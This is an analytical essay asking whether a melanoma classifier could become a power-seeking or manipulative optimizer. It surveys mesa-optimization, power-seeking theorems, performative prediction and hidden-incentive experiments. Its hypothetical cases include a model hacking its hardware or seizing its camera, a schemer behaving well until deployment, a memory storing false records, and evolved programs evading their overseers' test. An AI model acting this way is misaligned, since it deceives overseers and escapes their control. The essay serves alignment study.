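The post considers a series of proposals. If a model gets points for predicting what a camera will record, the perfect strategy is to seize the camera and feed it blank images forever. One proposed fix is to have the model predict what would have happened if it had given no prediction, and optimize only its current prediction. But it could still affect the world in other ways, such as by hacking the computer it runs on. The next proposal is to train the model by gradient descent on a fixed dataset and never act on its outputs during training, so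 that it has no occasion to learn manipulation or hacking.

According to the post, this isn't enough if the predictor is smart and general. Such a system already makes "thousands of decisions per second" about which inputs to attend to, which computations to run first and when to stop, and training has tuned all these decisions toward better predictions. Once it can hack its hardware for more computing power, it would naturally use that ability to improve its predictions too. The post presents this as a default assumption, and its author admits being unsure of it.

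The argument depends heavily on what "decisions" means. A melanoma network might rely more on a mole's border than on a hair lying across it. That is a decision only in the sense that training found weights with this effect, because they lowered the loss. Hacking never lowered the loss on any training image. For the same pattern to extend to hacking, the network would need to represent something like "whatever improves my predictions" and look for ways to bring it about.

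A commenter on the post doubted that gradient descent would ever produce a perfect schemer, because an imperfect one would have to come first, and it would make mistakes. For example, it might behave well in training except that it mistakes one melanoma image in a thousand for a real patient's and, as part of some plan, outputs 0.01 instead of 0.90. The loss on that image would rise from 0.11 to 4.61, adding 0.0045 to the average loss over these melanomas. That increase is small, but gradient descent would act to reduce it on every pass through the data, and on fixed data the scheming would not lower the loss elsewhere to offset it.

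The post's author replied that the dangerous part could be too dumb to try anything early in training, and smart enough later to behave well until deployment. The network's outputs in training would then match those of a harmless network, so training wouldn't favor the harmless one. The commenter answered that the same is true of a network that behaves well in training and then crashes, or shows everyone a picture of a paperclip, and that matching the training data doesn't make any of these likely.

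I think the commenter has the stronger argument for a narrow classifier. The reply works only if the network goes from harmless to expert deceiver with hardly any damaging mistakes in between, and photographs of moles teach it nothing about deception. The gap between harmless and expert deceiver is smaller for a predictor that has learned from text on every subject.

### From having a goal to taking servers

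Even if a classifier acquired a goal, it wouldn't necessarily seek computing power. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith (2024) lists what must be true for an AI to rationally try to take over the world, and notes that the list also applies to smaller grabs for resources.

The argument first requires that the system's goals include some outcome in the world. "Give the best probability for this picture" concerns a single computation, and the system is finished once it has done it. More clinics, more pictures and running the system for longer would all serve the goal "Make as many correct diagnoses as possible". Both goals lead to the same output for any given picture.

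The system also has to think of the plan, which means following consequences from one subject into another. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition* gives the example of a chess move that wins a game, which wins a tournament, which wins prize money, which pays for a rental car to go and get milk. A network like PanDerm has no way to connect what it has learned about skin to a plan for getting servers.

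A short deadline can also remove the reason to seize power. Carlsmith points out that taking over the world doesn't help you get somebody coffee within five minutes if the takeover would take longer than that. A classifier answers in a fraction of a second. Donald Hobson, in the comments on Krueger's post, doubted that a short horizon is much protection. An agent that cares only about the next hour might create a helper that cares only about the first hour of its own existence, which might create another, and so on for eons. Krueger replied that a system that only optimizes its current decision shouldn't be making helpers, except by accident.

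More computing power also has to improve the result, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares require in their theorem. It doesn't improve the output of a network that performs a fixed number of multiplications. Bostrom answers cases like this with the example of an AI whose task is to make at least one paperclip, and which takes over the world so that it can keep checking that the paperclip exists. A classifier with the goal of being certain could recheck its answers in the same way. But, as Carlsmith says, the paperclip story works only if taking over the world has practically no downside. Even a 1% chance that the attempt ends with the AI shut down and its paperclip destroyed would make the plan look much worse.

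The same calculation applies to servers. Suppose a diagnostic system whose only goal is accuracy gets 95% of cases right, and would get 96% right with stolen computing power. If its operators catch it stealing, they shut it down and it gets nothing right. With a probability q of being caught, stealing gives it an average accuracy of 96(1 − q)%, which is worse than 95% if q is above about 1%. As the system gets better at its task, it has less to gain from stealing. If it already gets 99% right and theft would raise that to 99.5%, it should refuse any risk of being caught above about 0.5%.

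There may also be easier ways to get the computing power, such as the hospital providing it. In the comments on Carlsmith's post, Matthew Barnett argued more broadly that an AI could sell its work and buy what it wants, which usually takes fewer resources and is safer than fighting for it. Erich Grunewald replied that peaceful trade might also have suited early humans better than violence, yet the Neanderthals died out, largely because of what humans did. Barnett accepted that such things happen, but not that they happen by default.

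Carlsmith thinks the classic argument depends heavily on the assumption that AIs could take over very easily and in many different ways. Such an AI would hardly need to consider the risk of failure, and if its values ruled out one method, it could use another. Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously, but a mole classifier doesn't learn hacking or persuasion by becoming more accurate.

### What the theorems leave unproved

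Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, thinks that Bostrom's thesis conflates separate claims. One is that power would help with a wide range of goals, and another is that a wide range of agents will therefore pursue it. The argument for catastrophe requires a stronger claim, that these agents will pursue power so far that humanity permanently loses control. Thorstad, for example, has many uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank even if he were certain to succeed, because he also cares about things like fairness and the law.

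On this view, Benson-Tilsen and Soares mostly proved that an agent that cares nothing about people won't treat them well. Thorstad compares this to how he treats coffee beans. Their stronger result covers agents that care a little about people, but someone has to set how much the agent values each region. Designers could give the human region a high value, which would give the agent a reason to move resources into it.

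Thorstad also examines a later, more sophisticated theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) about how many reward functions favor keeping options open. In a simple example, an agent can either shut down, which is a single state, or enter a room with two states and stay in whichever it likes. If the rewards 1, 2 and 3 are assigned to the three states at random, the highest reward will be in the room two times out of three, so a patient agent will usually avoid shutting down. Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this result and conjecture that optimal agents will tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

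Thorstad replies by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a big network of harmless states in which the agent does things like count sheep and from which it can never return. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that under most reward functions, the agent will go there for good. If a sensible agent would see that these states are much alike and not be drawn to them, then counting states doesn't tell us much about shutdown either. If we instead accept the result, there is an easy way to make the agent harmless. Either way, the behavior favored under most possible reward functions is poor evidence about the few that engineers would actually choose.

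Among the view's defenders, Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that real systems can't maximize utility perfectly, but they expect that a powerful system that comes close would take the same resources as a perfect maximizer if it could work out how. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli also defend the view, suggesting that reinforcement learning will give advanced agents internal goals and that most reward settings will produce agents that seek power. They call this speculation, and Thorstad objects that it goes well beyond anything they have proved.

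A different reply is that worry doesn't require proof. Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, argued under Krueger's post that even a 1% chance that capable systems turn into agents should affect how people build them. Demski added that the worry does need some specific reason, since it would have made no sense to demand proof that an atomic bomb wouldn't become an agent. One such reason is that intelligence and goal-directed behavior tend to go together in nature. Demski also allowed that even very advanced image classifiers might never have the problem, but said that someone would eventually use the same technology for reinforcement learning or ask a powerful model to imitate an agent.

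## The view that it depends on the algorithm training has produced

The first view predicts what a classifier will do from how people trained it, and the second from how capable it is. Hubinger and colleagues look instead at the algorithm it has learned, because two systems with the same training data and the same scores can learn different algorithms.

They define an optimizer as a system that searches for ways to meet an objective represented inside it, so whether something is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, not its behavior. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very reliably, but it doesn't search for ways to do so, because its designer already did that. Similarly, they hold that training optimizes neural networks that classify images to make few errors, but that the networks generally don't optimize anything themselves.

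The words "in general" leave room for exceptions. Gradient descent searches through possible weights, and some of the networks it could find carry out searches of their own. Such a network is a learned optimizer, and it brings a second objective with it. The training objective is what gradient descent uses to choose between networks, and engineers write it down. The learned optimizer's own objective is what the network uses to choose between its options, and nobody writes that down. In symbols,

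θ* = argmax over θ of E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax over π of E[O_mesa(π | θ)].

Here θ is the network's weights, π is a policy, and "argmax" means the choice that gives the highest value. O_base is the training objective (for a classifier, the negative of the loss), and O_mesa is the network's own objective. The network follows the policy that does best on O_mesa, but training only measures how well that policy does on O_base. Any O_mesa that leads to good scores on the training examples is therefore good enough for training.

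Suppose engineers reward an agent for reaching doors in a maze, and every door in training is red. The agent may have learned to reach doors, or to reach red things. In a new maze with blue doors and red furniture, an agent that learned to reach red things would navigate skillfully to the furniture.

Hubinger explained in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021) why the definition is about internal structure. Networks that behave identically in training have the same loss, so which one training produces depends on the kinds of internal structure gradient descent tends to find. Nobody can estimate how likely gradient descent is to find an optimizer without saying what an optimizer looks like inside.

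### Four programs with the same score

Imagine four melanoma programs that all get 90% of the same test pictures right.

The matcher is the network from the worked example with more layers. It looks for patterns in a single pass of fixed arithmetic, so more servers would let the clinic process more patients at once but wouldn't improve any diagnosis.

The searcher looks for the best explanation of the picture, and its answer depends on whether that explanation includes a melanoma. It contains a rough model of how skin, hair, lighting and lesions combine to make a photograph. It uses the model to compute the picture that one possible explanation would produce, compares this with the real picture, and then tries another explanation. If an explanation has ten parts with four options each, there are 4^10, or 1,048,576, possible explanations. At 1,000 explanations a second, trying them all takes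 about 17 minutes. If the clinic allows one second per picture, the searcher can try only about a tenth of one percent of them. A thousand times more computing power would let it try about 95%, so its answers might well improve. Once it has tried every explanation, more servers would not help.

The scheduler also searches for explanations, but it plans its own computation too, choosing which explanation to test next, which results to save and when to stop. Abram Demski points out in *Selection vs Control* (2019) that good search algorithms already do something like this, because every test takes processing time. Some build a model of which options are likely to score well, and if each test takes long enough, it may be worth using that model to plan the next one. With more computing power, the scheduler would plan more tests for the difficult pictures. It may even contain a number for how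 much computing time it has left, and its plans would score better if that number were higher. But it can only test an explanation, save a result or stop.

The planner plans over events in the world, using a model that includes the clinic, the doctors and their computers. It predicts what would follow from each answer it could give and outputs the one with the best predicted consequences. Say its objective is the number of correct diagnoses the clinic records over the next ten years. On the test pictures, the best plan was always to give its actual estimate, so it also scored 90%. More computing power would let it predict consequences further ahead and compare more plans. It is the only one of the four that could make getting more computing power a step in a plan. For instance, it might give answers that lead the clinic to buy a bigger machine. Seizing a server would be much harder, because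 it can only output a number.

### Solving a problem and steering the world

The searcher and the planner are both optimizers, but only the planner is a cause for concern. Joar Skalse, one of Hubinger's co-authors, discussed this difference in *Two senses of “optimizer”* (2019). An optimizer in the first sense solves a computational problem, while an optimizer in the second sense pushes its surroundings toward a particular state. A program that finds the highest value of a formula under given constraints is an optimizer in the first sense. If you connected its output to a robot's controls, you would have no reason to expect the robot to pursue anything. A simple reinforcement learner that keeps its estimates in a table is an optimizer in the second sense, although it runs no internal search.

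Skalse thinks some arguments about AI switch from one sense to the other, and quotes a passage from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as an example. Bostrom describes software that searches for the solution to a problem and begins by planning its search, including how best to use its computing power. It may then happen to find a plan that starts with acquiring more computers and eliminating people who might interrupt it. The software is a scheduler at the start of the passage and a planner by the end, and Skalse objects that Bostrom doesn't explain the change. Skalse suspects that parts of Yudkowsky's *Dreams of Friendliness* do the same.

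Skalse compares a computer that solves huge problems of this kind very quickly with one that solves them and also tries to stop people from turning it off. The computer that doesn't resist might be the better solver, so the difference isn't simply one of power.

In the comments on *Two senses of “optimizer”*, people disagreed about whether a good enough solver would start to steer. One commenter argued that pure solvers don't exist, because a real program has to rearrange the matter it runs on to produce its answer. Such a program already acts on the world, the commenter said, and only engineering keeps its effects inside the computer. Others replied that every program changes its surroundings a little, but that steering means systematically bringing about a certain state. A program that finds the shortest route through a list of cities may warm the room, but it doesn't steer the room toward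 a particular temperature. This reply seems right, though a program that doesn't steer could still cause accidents.

Another commenter gave a stronger defense of Bostrom. Imagine a system that looks for whichever program would produce its answer fastest, then runs that program. One candidate might use the computer's circuits to send radio signals to a nearby router, hack a bank account, order better hardware and finish the calculation on it. If the system correctly predicts that this program would finish first, it will run the program, even though its only aim was to answer quickly. Skalse replied that a search inside a very intelligent system need not have access to everything the system knows. The commenter also suggested a fix: rate programs by a fixed formula for how many steps they need, rather than by when they would actually finish, so that faster hardware wouldn't improve a program's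 rating.

To go wrong in this way, the scheduler would need to choose among arbitrary programs and predict their effects on equipment outside the computer. A scheduler that only chooses which explanation of a mole to test next does neither, however well it chooses.

*Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions* (2019), by Steven Byrnes, gives an example closer to ordinary training, in which a system learns to fill in hidden parts of a fixed set of files. Byrnes suggested that if the system knew enough about the world, it might work out that it was an AI and that its operations could affect its data, and it might then start choosing predictions for their effects. A commenter on the post objected that gradient descent works against manipulative answers, because they are worse predictions now even if they make later ones easier. Byrnes was sympathetic, having made much the same argument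 a few weeks before.

It may be more plausible that training turns a solver into something that steers. One of Skalse's commenters agreed that a solver generally won't modify itself in this way, but expected many systems to start as solvers and steer later in training, because gradient descent can rewrite them from outside. Another thought that any part of a system that is optimized for performance, but not designed in detail, could pick up whatever strategies work. It might do this by the selected route, without a good model of its surroundings. Both suggestions apply only if steering improves the score during training, which it doesn't on a fixed set of mole photographs.

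Rohin Shah suggested that the answer depends on whether the system has knowledge about its environment. If somebody encoded how the world works as an enormous logic puzzle and asked a solver for the actions that would achieve some goal, the result would look like steering. He was less sure about a solver that finds the plan but doesn't carry it out. The goal in this example comes from whoever writes the puzzle, so improving the solver makes it more dangerous if someone misuses it, but doesn't give it aims of its own.

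Skalse didn't deny that a supposed solver could turn out to steer, but argued that people should give reasons for thinking so instead of assuming it.

### What makes a learned optimizer more likely

Hubinger and colleagues list conditions that would make training more or less likely to produce a learned optimizer. They based the list on theory, because they expected learned optimizers mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019.

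Their most detailed argument is about how varied the task is. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the number of remaining options. Suppose that training can supply P bits in total and that the task has N situations, each needing a completely different policy. Training could spend everything on tuning the network for each situation. Or it could spend f(x) bits on building a network that does x bits of searching by itself whenever it meets a situation. Each situation then gets

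(P − f(x))/N + x

bits, and they assume that training picks the x that makes this largest. Say that P is 1,000 and each bit of search ability costs ten bits of training, so f(x) = 10x. With only two situations, tuning alone gives each one 500 bits, while putting everything into search gives 100. With a hundred situations, tuning gives each one only 10 bits and search still gives 100. In this example, search wins as soon as there are more than ten situations. They call this a toy model with many questionable simplifications.

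N counts the situations that need different policies, so it is probably small for the melanoma contest. The contest has 33,126 images, but many of the same patterns of color and border help classify different moles. Chess is very different, because positions branch in so many directions that the best programs in 2019 had a search built in by their programmers.

The need for compact solutions could favor search even when the task isn't varied. A list of every turn in one long maze is longer than a general method for solving mazes. If training strongly favors short descriptions, it might produce a network that can solve any maze after seeing only one. Similarly, a short model of skin and lighting might replace many separate patterns, which would favor the searcher over the matcher. Compactness gives the planner no particular advantage, because its description must also include doctors and computers.

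Tasks that involve people are another risk factor. People make plans, so predicting them well may require machinery for planning, which a network could then reuse to make its own plans. Such machinery would do little to help a network classify melanomas. Doctors' choices about which moles to photograph may leave patterns in the data, but a network can exploit those patterns without modeling how doctors think. Hubinger and colleagues also suggest keeping tasks narrow to avoid learned optimizers, and melanoma classification is among the narrowest tasks.

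Gradient descent has to be able to reach the algorithm through small changes that mostly improve the score. A partly built search procedure may not improve the score at all, whereas a matcher gets a bit better with each useful pattern it picks up, so it is easy to reach. A bigger network can implement more algorithms, so engineers who improve a classifier by making it bigger somewhat raise the chance that these include a learned optimizer, though the task still has to reward search.

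More training on the same images might raise it too, as Hubinger argued on AXRP. The argument starts from double descent, in which a network's errors on new examples first fall and then rise as it learns its training examples, but can fall again if training continues after it fits them perfectly. Hubinger attributed the second fall to the extra training selecting the simplest of the many networks that fit the data, and argued that search is a simple procedure. But he had no strong results showing that search is simple in the relevant sense, because researchers don't understand well which networks gradient descent favors.

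Penalizing long running times should favor stored answers and rules of thumb over search. Hubinger compares a search procedure with a table that lists in advance what the procedure would do in every case. The table is enormous but fast, while the procedure is short but has to work through its options each time. Having few layers also makes search harder, because the network has few steps in which to propose options and refine them.

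Ivan Vendrov develops this into a more general objection in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022). Human programmers like short programs because they are easy to write, but short programs can be very slow. For example, perhaps the shortest way to sort a list is to shuffle it until it happens to be in order. Gradient descent instead has to work within fixed limits on computation and memory, such as 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiplications per step and 100 kilobytes for intermediate results. Any computation used to consider bad options is then unavailable for producing a better direct answer. Vendrov makes an exception for tasks such as random mazes, which have no shortcuts.

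John Wentworth replied in the comments that efficient search relies mainly on methods other than listing options. People solve hard problems by breaking them into smaller ones and using analogies, and Wentworth counts that as search because it works on a very wide range of problems. This weakens Vendrov's argument as it applies to systems that have to solve many kinds of problems, but it matters less for classifying moles, where general problem-solving would be of little use.

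Memory also matters, because a network that can save intermediate results has more time to complete a search. An ordinary melanoma network keeps nothing from one picture to the next. Another condition is how directly the design is specified. Evolution specifies a brain through DNA, and this bottleneck may favor compact designs such as optimizers. Gradient descent sets every weight directly, so it lacks the bottleneck, but an outer loop that learned one method of designing networks for many tasks might reintroduce it.

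Overall, the melanoma network seems unlikely to contain a learned optimizer. Its size and long training may make one more likely, but nearly everything about the task makes one less likely. Hubinger guessed in 2021 that most of the systems people were training at the time were not optimizers.

### A classifier with a trained memory

A clinic may well want its classifier to have a memory, so it can compare this year's photograph of a mole with last year's. In *Optimization and goals*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes how a design with a memory could develop goals nobody intended.

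The design has two parts. At each step t, the memory is in a state s_t and the system receives an observation x_t. A function A chooses the action from the memory, and a function S updates the memory:

a_t = A(s_t) and s_(t+1) = S(s_t, x_t).

A person rates how much they approve of each possible action at each step. Engineers then train A and S together to maximize the total rating over sequences recorded while earlier versions of the system controlled a robot. A is just a classifier that labels each memory state with the action people would most approve of at that moment, so it can't evaluate later consequences.

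S is different because its space is limited and it has to keep what will be useful later. Suppose the clinic's memory has room for one note. A note about today's lighting would raise the score on the next picture by 1 point, while a note about the mole's size would raise the score on each of the next ten pictures by half a point, for a total of 5. Training on the total favors the note about size, so S learns to accept a lower score on the next picture for a higher total. Christiano expects a strong enough S to do this by predicting the future, including how its own memory will change.

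While S trains on recordings, it can't affect events, because the robot's actions are already fixed. Once engineers release S, what it stores affects what it does and what happens next. A good general learner might notice that somebody tends to remind it when it forgets where something is, and it could then start using such patterns. For example, it might store a false memory that the user asked it to write a fact down. The user would disapprove of the pointless note, but having the fact on paper would help S for a long time. In the most extreme version, which Christiano calls facetious, S falsely remembers a request to build another AI whose goal is to maximize S's future rewards.

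If this is right, a scheduler could turn into a planner even though nobody rewarded it for affecting the world. The argument's weak point is that S has no examples of storing falsehoods to learn from in the recordings. To do so, it would have to treat the effects of its memory on the world as one more pattern to use, like those it learned in training. Christiano assumes that S is far more capable than the networks of the time, and doesn't know whether goals would appear before or after human-level performance. A memory that only compared photographs of moles is unlikely to be such a general learner.

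The obvious fixes have drawbacks. Engineers could train each memory update only for its effect on the next step, but S might lose information that matters later. They could also have people approve the memory updates directly, but somebody would have to work out how S should store its knowledge.

### Danger without search

Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for the coherent but unsafe objectives they worry about. Search doesn't seem sufficient, because a classifier that searches can try a million explanations of a photograph without any of them being a plan.

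In *Malign generalization without internal search* (2020), Matthew Barnett argues that search isn't necessary either. Barnett imagines a lunar lander that trains only on red landing pads and learns a few fixed rules, with no search or explicit objective. For example, if it sees red to its left, it runs the left thruster at 45% and the right one at 50%. If it were sent to a place with a blue landing pad and a red crater, it would fly competently into the crater.

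Hubinger replied in the comments that a system probably needs optimization to become capable enough to pose a serious risk, but was quite uncertain about this. Barnett answered that simple rules could call on very capable subroutines, such as one that proves theorems. Some of these subroutines might search, but the mistake would still be in the rules that call them. Hubinger also gave an example on AXRP that shows how far rules of thumb may go. OpenAI Five played the video game Dota 2 at a roughly professional level and certainly looked as if it was trying to win, but Hubinger guessed that it was mostly a large collection of rules of thumb with no very coherent objective.

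Barnett had already argued in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* (2019) that the definition might not even cover humans, the standard example of a learned optimizer. Barnett thinks people usually consider three or four options at most when they make a decision, and rely mostly on rules of thumb. One of Hubinger's co-authors agreed that their analysis could have been broader. This co-author cared most about the claim that a system's goals can differ from what training selected for, whether or not the system pursues them by search.

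Another commenter argued that even a little planning can matter a lot, using the example of three prisoners. Alice thinks only about escape. Carol reads and exercises, and would leave only if she happened to find an open door. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day but spends the other hour working on his escape. If the prison has five independent layers of security that are each 90% reliable, Carol's chance of getting past all of them is 0.1^5, or one in 100,000. Bob can look for a way to make all five fail at once, so the risk he poses is much closer to Alice's than to Carol's. Similarly, a classifier that works like the matcher on nearly every picture could contain a planner that rarely affects its answers.

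These objections are a reason to look for goals inside a network without assuming that it pursues them by search. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) proposes intervening on a system to test whether it stores information about a goal or only appears to have one.

The four melanoma programs have the same score, but the task still makes training more likely to produce some of them than others. The planner's model of clinics and computers would use weights and computing time without lowering the loss on pictures of skin. Hubinger makes a similar point on AXRP about a giant table that lists everything a dangerous optimizer would do. The table would be just as dangerous, but it would have to store so much that training is very unlikely to find it.

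This reasoning is much weaker for a melanoma classifier that engineers build by adapting a large language model, because the model may have learned about servers before they train it on images of moles.

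## Whether the training setup rewards influence on the world

A classifier with no internal planner could still come to influence the world through selection, but only if the training setup gives a version a better score when its answers change the examples it later receives.

### The term that ordinary training leaves out

Let θ stand for the classifier's weights, z for an example together with its label, and ℓ(z; θ) for the loss on that example. When the data are fixed, each example has a probability P(z) that doesn't depend on θ, and gradient descent follows

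Σ P(z) ∇ℓ(z; θ),

which is the gradient of the loss averaged over all examples. The theorem of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues covers this case. If the classifier's answers affect its later examples, the probabilities become P_θ(z), and the average loss L(θ) can change in two ways. Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, split its full derivative accordingly. For a list of possible examples, it is

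∇L(θ) = Σ P_θ(z) ∇ℓ(z; θ) + Σ ℓ(z; θ) ∇P_θ(z).

The first sum is the effect of answering the same examples differently. The second is the effect of changing which examples appear, for instance by making difficult ones rarer.

Ordinary gradient descent computes only the first sum. It uses whatever examples have arrived and doesn't account for the fact that a different θ would have brought different ones. Izzo and colleagues show that engineers can add the second sum back. Their method records several earlier models and the data that followed each one, then uses the differences to estimate how the data change with θ. An outer loop can have a similar effect without this estimate, because the results it compares already include the changed data.

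### A forecast that helps to make itself true

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers who see a high forecast withdraw their money, which makes a run more likely. In a simplified version with invented numbers, a forecast of θ leads to a run with probability p = 0.1 + 0.8θ. The expected squared error is then

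p(1 − p) + (p − θ)².

The first part comes from chance and would remain even if the forecast were exactly right. The second part is the forecast's own inaccuracy.

| Forecast θ | Probability of a run p | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.82 | 0.756 | 0.189 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.154 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Suppose the newspaper starts with a forecast of 0.9 and retrains after seeing how often runs follow. They follow 82% of the time, so the new forecast is 0.82. That lowers the rate to 75.6%, so the next forecast is 0.756, and so on until the forecast settles at 0.5. Each new forecast is the best one for the data the newspaper has just collected, yet the error rises every time, from 0.154 to 0.189 and eventually to 0.25. A forecast of 0 or 1 would have had an error of 0.10.

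The two parts of the derivative explain this. At a forecast of 0.6, the first part is 2(θ − p) = 0.04. Gradient descent uses only this part, so it lowers the forecast toward 0.5. The second part is 0.8(1 − 2θ) = −0.16. The sum is −0.12, so a method that used both parts would raise the forecast toward 1.

An outer loop would also move forecasts away from 0.5. If five newspapers in five towns, each with its own bank, forecast 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, their errors are 0.226, 0.244, 0.25, 0.244 and 0.226. If somebody keeps replacing the worst forecaster with a slightly altered copy of one of the best, the forecasts will drift toward 0 or 1, even though no part of the system represents what a bank run is.

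Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues named this kind of problem in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a model "performatively stable" if retraining it on data shaped by its own predictions would leave it unchanged, like the forecast of 0.5. A "performatively optimal" model has the lowest error when its effect on the data is included, like the forecasts of 0 and 1. If the model doesn't affect the data, the stable and optimal models are the same. They also proved that repeated retraining reaches a stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the data respond weakly enough to the model.

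*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) showed that a stable model can be the worst one possible. For squared error, its results imply that retraining settles when the feedback is weaker than 1, but may settle on the worst forecast when the feedback is stronger than 0.5. In the bank example, the feedback is 0.8, and a forecast of 0.5 is indeed the worst available.

A forecast of 0.5 scores worst, but it is accurate, because a run follows it half the time. A forecast of 1 scores much better, but it leads to a run only 90% of the time, so it overstates the danger. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that under fairly mild conditions the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate. In 948 randomly generated cases with five possible outcomes, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10. They also found that repeated retraining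 and repeated gradient descent lead to accurate forecasts, so leaving out the second term helps protect against manipulation.

Finding the best-scoring model is also harder than finding a stable one. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, explain that engineers can check whether a model is stable by looking at the data collected after it is put into use. To know that it scores best, they would have to know how the world would respond to every other model. An outer loop gets this information by putting many versions into use and waiting for the results. That is easy on a website with millions of visitors, but a melanoma clinic might wait months for enough biopsies to compare two versions. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, identify a further problem, a trade-off between changing the world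 and learning from it. In the worst case, an app's existing users make its predictions look right while the wider population does the opposite.

### Asking for a forecast under each possible response

One remedy is to ask what would happen under each possible response to the forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a stylized Covid example in which the authorities act whenever the forecast probability of an outbreak is above one half, and their action always prevents it. No single forecast can be right, because the authorities prevent the outbreak if the forecast is high and let it happen if it is low. But separate forecasts for each response can both be right, since an outbreak is certain if the authorities don't act and impossible if they do.

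The people who receive such forecasts still choose what to do, so a predictor could raise its score by misleading them. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) repeats an example with two actions, the first with a 50% chance of a good outcome and the second with a 25% chance. If the predictor reports these chances accurately, people take the first action, and its average logarithmic score is ln 0.5, or −0.69. If it instead reports only a 20% chance for the first action, people take the second, whose outcome is easier to predict, and the average score rises to −0.56.

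Hudson's solution is to score several predictors by how much each one beats the others. A predictor then gains nothing by steering people toward an easier case, because doing so helps the others just as much. In a small simulated environment, training this way prevented manipulation and removed manipulation that models had already learned.

### Armstrong's ten datasets

In *Plausibly, almost every powerful algorithm would be manipulative*, Armstrong imagines a training setup and suspects that the melanoma classifier it produces would manipulate people. Programmers have a large collection of slightly different image datasets and train the classifier on ten of them at a time. When the error on one dataset stays below 0.1 for a few runs, they replace it with a new one. A second system adjusts the training settings to lower the average error from day to day, not just within a single run.

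Suppose every new dataset starts with an error of 0.5, and the error falls by 0.04 per run (both numbers are invented). With good settings, a dataset reaches 0.1 after ten runs and is soon replaced by a new one. At any moment the ten datasets have errors spread between 0.5 and 0.1, so the average is about 0.3. With worse settings, such as a step size too large for the weights to settle precisely, the error on each dataset stops falling at 0.11, so no dataset is ever replaced and the average stays at 0.11. The second system will therefore keep the worse settings, and the classifier will never be trained on an eleventh dataset.

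In Armstrong's other example, the programmers add a precaution. If the error on a dataset suddenly doubles, they train on that dataset alone until the error comes down. Say nine datasets have an error of 0.5 and one has an error of 0.15, for an average of 0.465. If the error on that one jumps to 0.3, the classifier trains on it alone for a while, and its average error is only 0.3. Over many runs, the outer loop would favor settings that cause such jumps.

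Some commenters found the setup artificial. One asked whether long-term tuning of this kind is common enough to support a claim about almost every powerful algorithm, and pointed out that the behavior didn't seem to require a powerful algorithm. Armstrong replied that this was only the easiest of many possible examples, and that most algorithms in use probably have the potential to manipulate but lack the ability to discover how. He accepted that the behavior is much harder to produce if each training episode is scored only on its own results, but warned that programmers must then be sure no outer loop is running. After another commenter objected that "almost every" was too strong, Armstrong softened the title.

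A more technical objection challenged the post's claim that gradient descent would select the bad settings. A gradient computed on a batch of images depends only on the loss on those images, so it has no term for which dataset comes next. Armstrong answered that readers could assume an evolutionary search, which tries different settings and keeps the ones that do well. A commenter then pointed out that the search would have to judge settings by their results since training began, not just on the current batch. The invented numbers are consistent with this, because good and bad settings perform about equally over the first ten runs and diverge only later.

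Another commenter asked whether a fixed training procedure would prevent the problem. Armstrong said it wouldn't, because a fixed procedure can include a rule for swapping datasets. Fixed-data training also requires that the examples not depend on the classifier's performance.

People also disagreed about how to describe the result. Armstrong wrote that the true loss had turned out to be "keep each dataset loss just above 0.1". One commenter replied that the loss was still the average error, and that keeping each dataset's loss above 0.1 lowered that average in this setup. The commenter's description seems more accurate, and it doesn't require a new goal to appear. Armstrong uses "manipulation" for anything that looks like manipulative behavior to humans, and doubts that a better definition exists. By that standard, behavior caused by a badly chosen step size can count as manipulation, though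 it is very different from persuading or deceiving people. Armstrong acknowledges that the examples contain no disaster, but argues that nobody can yet draw a clear line between mild and disastrous manipulation.

The thread also includes a real case from digital evolution research. A researcher named Ofria wanted to stop small self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it copied faster than its parent. After a while, copying rates began to rise anyway, because the test environment always used the same inputs and the programs had evolved to stop copying when they met those inputs. Ofria then made the test inputs random. Certain tasks sped up copying, and some programs evolved to perform those tasks only part of the time, so many of them passed the test by luck. The programs evolved ways to pass both versions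 of the test without any understanding of the experimenter.

### Experiments on hidden incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested the selected route directly in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They built small problems in which a learner can improve its score either by doing its job or by changing its own future inputs. They call an incentive to change the inputs "present" if doing so would raise the score, and "hidden" if the learner would not pick up the behavior more often than by chance, even with unlimited training.

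In the first problem, the learner predicts two random numbers at each step. Both average zero, so the intended answer is zero for each. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, a prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the average squared error now and removes 1 from it at the next step. The learner consists only of its two predictions, which gradient descent adjusts, so it can't contain a plan.

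The learners almost never used the trick when they were trained by gradient descent alone. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, an outer loop that runs many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, including their weights, and randomly changes settings such as the step size. The loss remained the same, but large populations often learned the trick. They learned it more often when the intervals were short, because the outer loop had more chances to copy.

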